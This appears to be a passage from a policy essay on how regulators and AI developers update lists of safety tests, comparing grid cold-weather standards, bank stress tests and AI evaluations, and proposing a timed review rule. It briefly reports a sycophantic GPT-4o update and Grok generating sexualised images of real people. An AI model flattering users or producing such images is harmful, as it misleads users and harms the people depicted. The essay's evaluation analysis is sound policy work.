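The Federal Reserve writes a new scenario every year, so it can start from current unemployment, house prices and interest rates. But a new scenario does not necessarily test a new danger. It has redesigned its main scenario three times since Silicon Valley Bank failed, and interest rates still fall in the 2026 version. Annual redesign also makes results harder to compare, because banks may lose less capital than the year before either because they are safer or because the scenario is easier.

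The EU's code requires developers to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. They must normally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months. They may have to update it sooner after a serious incident, a material change in the model's abilities or use, or evidence that an earlier evaluation was inaccurate.

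An incident can trigger a review of the list only after somebody has noticed harm. A review triggered by a capability result can come before any harm, but only if a test still measures the ability. A regulator therefore needs scheduled reviews as well, to catch whatever the triggers miss.

### How long it takes to add a test

The table counts from an event or publication that made each hazard hard to ignore.

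| Hazard | Starting point | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme cold | Texas outages, February 2021 | FERC orders a standard, June 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
| | | FERC approves it, February 2025 | 4 years |
| | | Planners must divide up the work, April 2026 | About 5 years |
| | | Planners must choose events and build models, April 2028 | About 7 years |
| | | Planners must finish the first assessment, April 2030 | About 9 years |
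| Sycophancy | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI publishes results from a sycophancy test, August 2025 | Over 3 months |
| Emotional reliance on a chatbot | Research by OpenAI and MIT, March 2025 | OpenAI adds it to its standard safety tests, October 2025 | 7 months |
| AI-generated intimate imagery | Face-swapped pornography spreads online, late 2017 | EU ban applies, 2 December 2026 | About 9 years |

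OpenAI was much faster than the regulators, but its rules apply only to itself and it can drop them. It published the sycophancy results in its system card for GPT-5 and announced the tests for emotional reliance in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last entry in the table is a ban rather than a test. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies will presumably have to test their models to be sure they comply, but they will choose how.

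The delays also depend heavily on the starting point. Counting from the severe freeze in Texas in February 2011 would add ten years to every figure for extreme cold. For intimate imagery, counting from the scandal around the turn of 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, would reduce the delay to less than a year.

More than half of the nine years for extreme cold comes after FERC's approval. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) gives planners 48 months from the standard's effective date to finish the first assessment. NERC justified the five-year interval between assessments by the data and coordination each one needs, and the first also requires new methods. When FERC (2025) approved the standard, it strongly encouraged planners to comply early if they could, but did not require them to.

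A simpler test could have filled some of this gap. As Kang notes, planners already run a study every year under the older standard. FERC could have asked each planner to run its existing model once more with the temperatures of February 2021. The results would have been crude, because neighbouring planners would have made different assumptions about imports, but they might still have revealed the worst weaknesses several years earlier.

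### Who can change each list

The power to change a scenario and the power to add a hazard often belong to different people.

| List | Who can change the scenarios or tests | Who can add a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Grid standard | NERC staff, or all the planning coordinators in a zone | NERC, after an industry ballot and with FERC's approval |
| Bank stress test | The Federal Reserve, after public comment | The Federal Reserve, after public comment |
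| EU code of practice | Each developer, for its own models | The experts and officials who revise the code |
| Practices banned by the EU's AI Act | Not applicable | The European Parliament and the member states' governments |
| California's law | Each developer, for its own models | The state legislature |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Under the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the code "as appropriate", particularly when new technical standards emerge, but the Act sets no interval. The European Commission must consider every year whether to propose changes to the list of banned practices, and legislators must agree to any changes it proposes.

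It makes sense for hazards to be harder to add than scenarios, because a new hazard can impose large costs on companies that had no reason to expect it. But the process should have a deadline. FERC had no deadline for drought or wildfire. Adding a hazard to California's list requires the legislature to pass a law, and no one has to respond to a proposal by a set date.

### Five years of progress in AI

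METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time.

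The next table applies doubling times of four and seven months to several review intervals. Seven months is METR's approximate figure for 2019 to 2025. The results are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether either rate will continue.

| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
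| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years | 32,768-fold | 380-fold |

At the faster rate, the length of task that the best model can handle doubles 15 times in five years. If it started at 16 hours, a suite would need tasks of about 524,000 hours, or more than 260 years of full-time work by one person, to still be hard enough at the end. Nobody could build that suite in advance. Even at the slower rate, each task would take about three years.

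An evaluator who found last year that a model could not complete a ten-hour cyberattack has little basis for assuming that this year's model can't. Still, a longer time horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous, since a model that works for a week may be no better at biology than one that works for a day.

### Saturation

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The suite was close to saturation, the point at which models score too near a test's maximum for it to separate them.

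Five tasks are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. If a model completes three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it completes all five, the true rate could still be as low as 55 percent. The suite therefore could not distinguish a model that can barely complete 16-hour tasks from one that can work for several weeks. The other 223 tasks would help little, because both models would complete nearly all of them.

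Evaluators need to start on harder tasks before a suite saturates. Suppose new tasks take six months to write, time and check. If the best model's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in those six months. For a suite that is reliable up to 16 hours, evaluators would have to start when that horizon reached about 5.7 hours. If they waited until it reached 16 hours, they would have no reliable measurement for six months, and the horizon might reach 45 hours by then.

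### When to retire, harden or keep a test

A test can still be useful when scores are high. If a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, the developer should keep the test and run it after every update, because an update can undo earlier safety training. The 1989 freeze should likewise stay on the list, because a grid that withstands it today may not do so after several coal plants close or thousands of homes switch to electric heating.

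The evaluator should instead harden a test of dangerous abilities once models complete nearly every simulated attack, because running the same test again would provide little information. The new version could use better-defended networks or longer tasks. Until it is ready, the regulator should treat the ability as present and require matching safeguards. If the evaluator dropped the old test without these safeguards, a developer could claim that no current test showed its model to be dangerous.

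A test should be retired if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's audit found that this had become true of SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators can sometimes remove the faulty tasks and keep the rest, but the remaining tasks may be easier than the original set. A regulator may also retire a test if a newer one detects the same failures at lower cost, but the regulator should first check this on models known to have those failures.

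Any change to a test makes its results no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. Suppose a zone is 500 megawatts short when tested against the 1989 freeze. Five years later, planners switch to a newer freeze and the zone is 900 megawatts short. They cannot tell from these figures whether the grid has weakened or the new freeze is harsher. If they also run the 1989 freeze on the new model of the grid and the zone is 700 megawatts short, they can attribute 200 megawatts of the increase to the grid and 200 to the weather.

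AI evaluators can do the same by running the old and new tests on the same models for at least one round. The error grows when a comparison spans several test changes. If each change adds an independent margin of error of 6 points, a comparison across four changes has a margin of about 12. Evaluators should therefore keep some older models available and run them on each new test, instead of relying on a long chain of comparisons.

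Even a change in the calculations can distort comparisons between models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a correction that cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Comparing an uncorrected figure for an old model with a corrected one for a new model would understate the progress between them.

### A worked update rule

NERC's draft procedure for events that planners propose is a useful starting point. It gave NERC 15 days to acknowledge a proposal, a panel of at least four people 90 days to review it, and NERC another 30 days to announce and explain its decision. A total of 135 days is quick for weather, but the length of task that AI models can complete might more than double in that time.

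A faster version for AI could begin a review whenever one of these things happens:

- a serious incident or near miss occurs that the current tests did not predict;
- the best model's time horizon reaches a third of the longest that the suite can measure reliably, or its score on a dangerous-capability test passes 80 percent;
- an evaluator finds that tasks have leaked or that more than 5 percent of them are faulty;
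- six months pass without any other review.

Developers would have to report the first three, and outside researchers could report them too. The regulator would then follow a timetable:

| Days after the report | Action |
|---|---|
| 5 | The regulator acknowledges the report |
| 30 | A panel publishes its decision to add, harden, retire or keep a test, with reasons |
| 60 | If the panel wants a new test, every covered developer runs an interim version and reports the results |
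| 240 | A permanent test replaces the interim one, or the interim one expires |

A poor result on an interim test would not automatically block a release, because a test written in a month will probably contain mistakes. The developer would have to explain how it would respond to the result. If the failure could contribute to mass deaths, the regulator could delay the release until the developer had fixed the problem. The regulator could extend an interim test once, by 90 days, if it published its reasons. Without an expiry date, a hurried test could remain in force for years because nobody had time to replace it.

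Permanent tests need a different kind of expiry. A pass would count for 12 months, and within that time the regulator would have to renew the test, make it harder or retire it. If the regulator did nothing, old passes would stop counting, but developers could use a substitute test approved by an independent evaluator, much as grid planners can develop their own events. The hazard would stay on the list until the regulator removed it by the same procedure it would use to add one, so the regulator's neglect could not end the duty to test for it.

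If this rule had existed when OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on 28 April 2025, the panel would have had to decide by 28 May, and developers would have run an interim test by 27 June. That deadline is about six weeks before OpenAI published its own results, and the test would also have applied to OpenAI's rivals.

The rule could produce more tests than developers can run properly. If an interim test takes 200 hours and the panel orders 20 a year, each developer would spend 4,000 hours a year on them. Limiting the panel to four tests at a time, each lasting six months, would cap this at about 1,600 hours. Once it reached the limit, the panel would have to finish or drop a test before adding another, and publish its reasons for choosing which hazard should wait.
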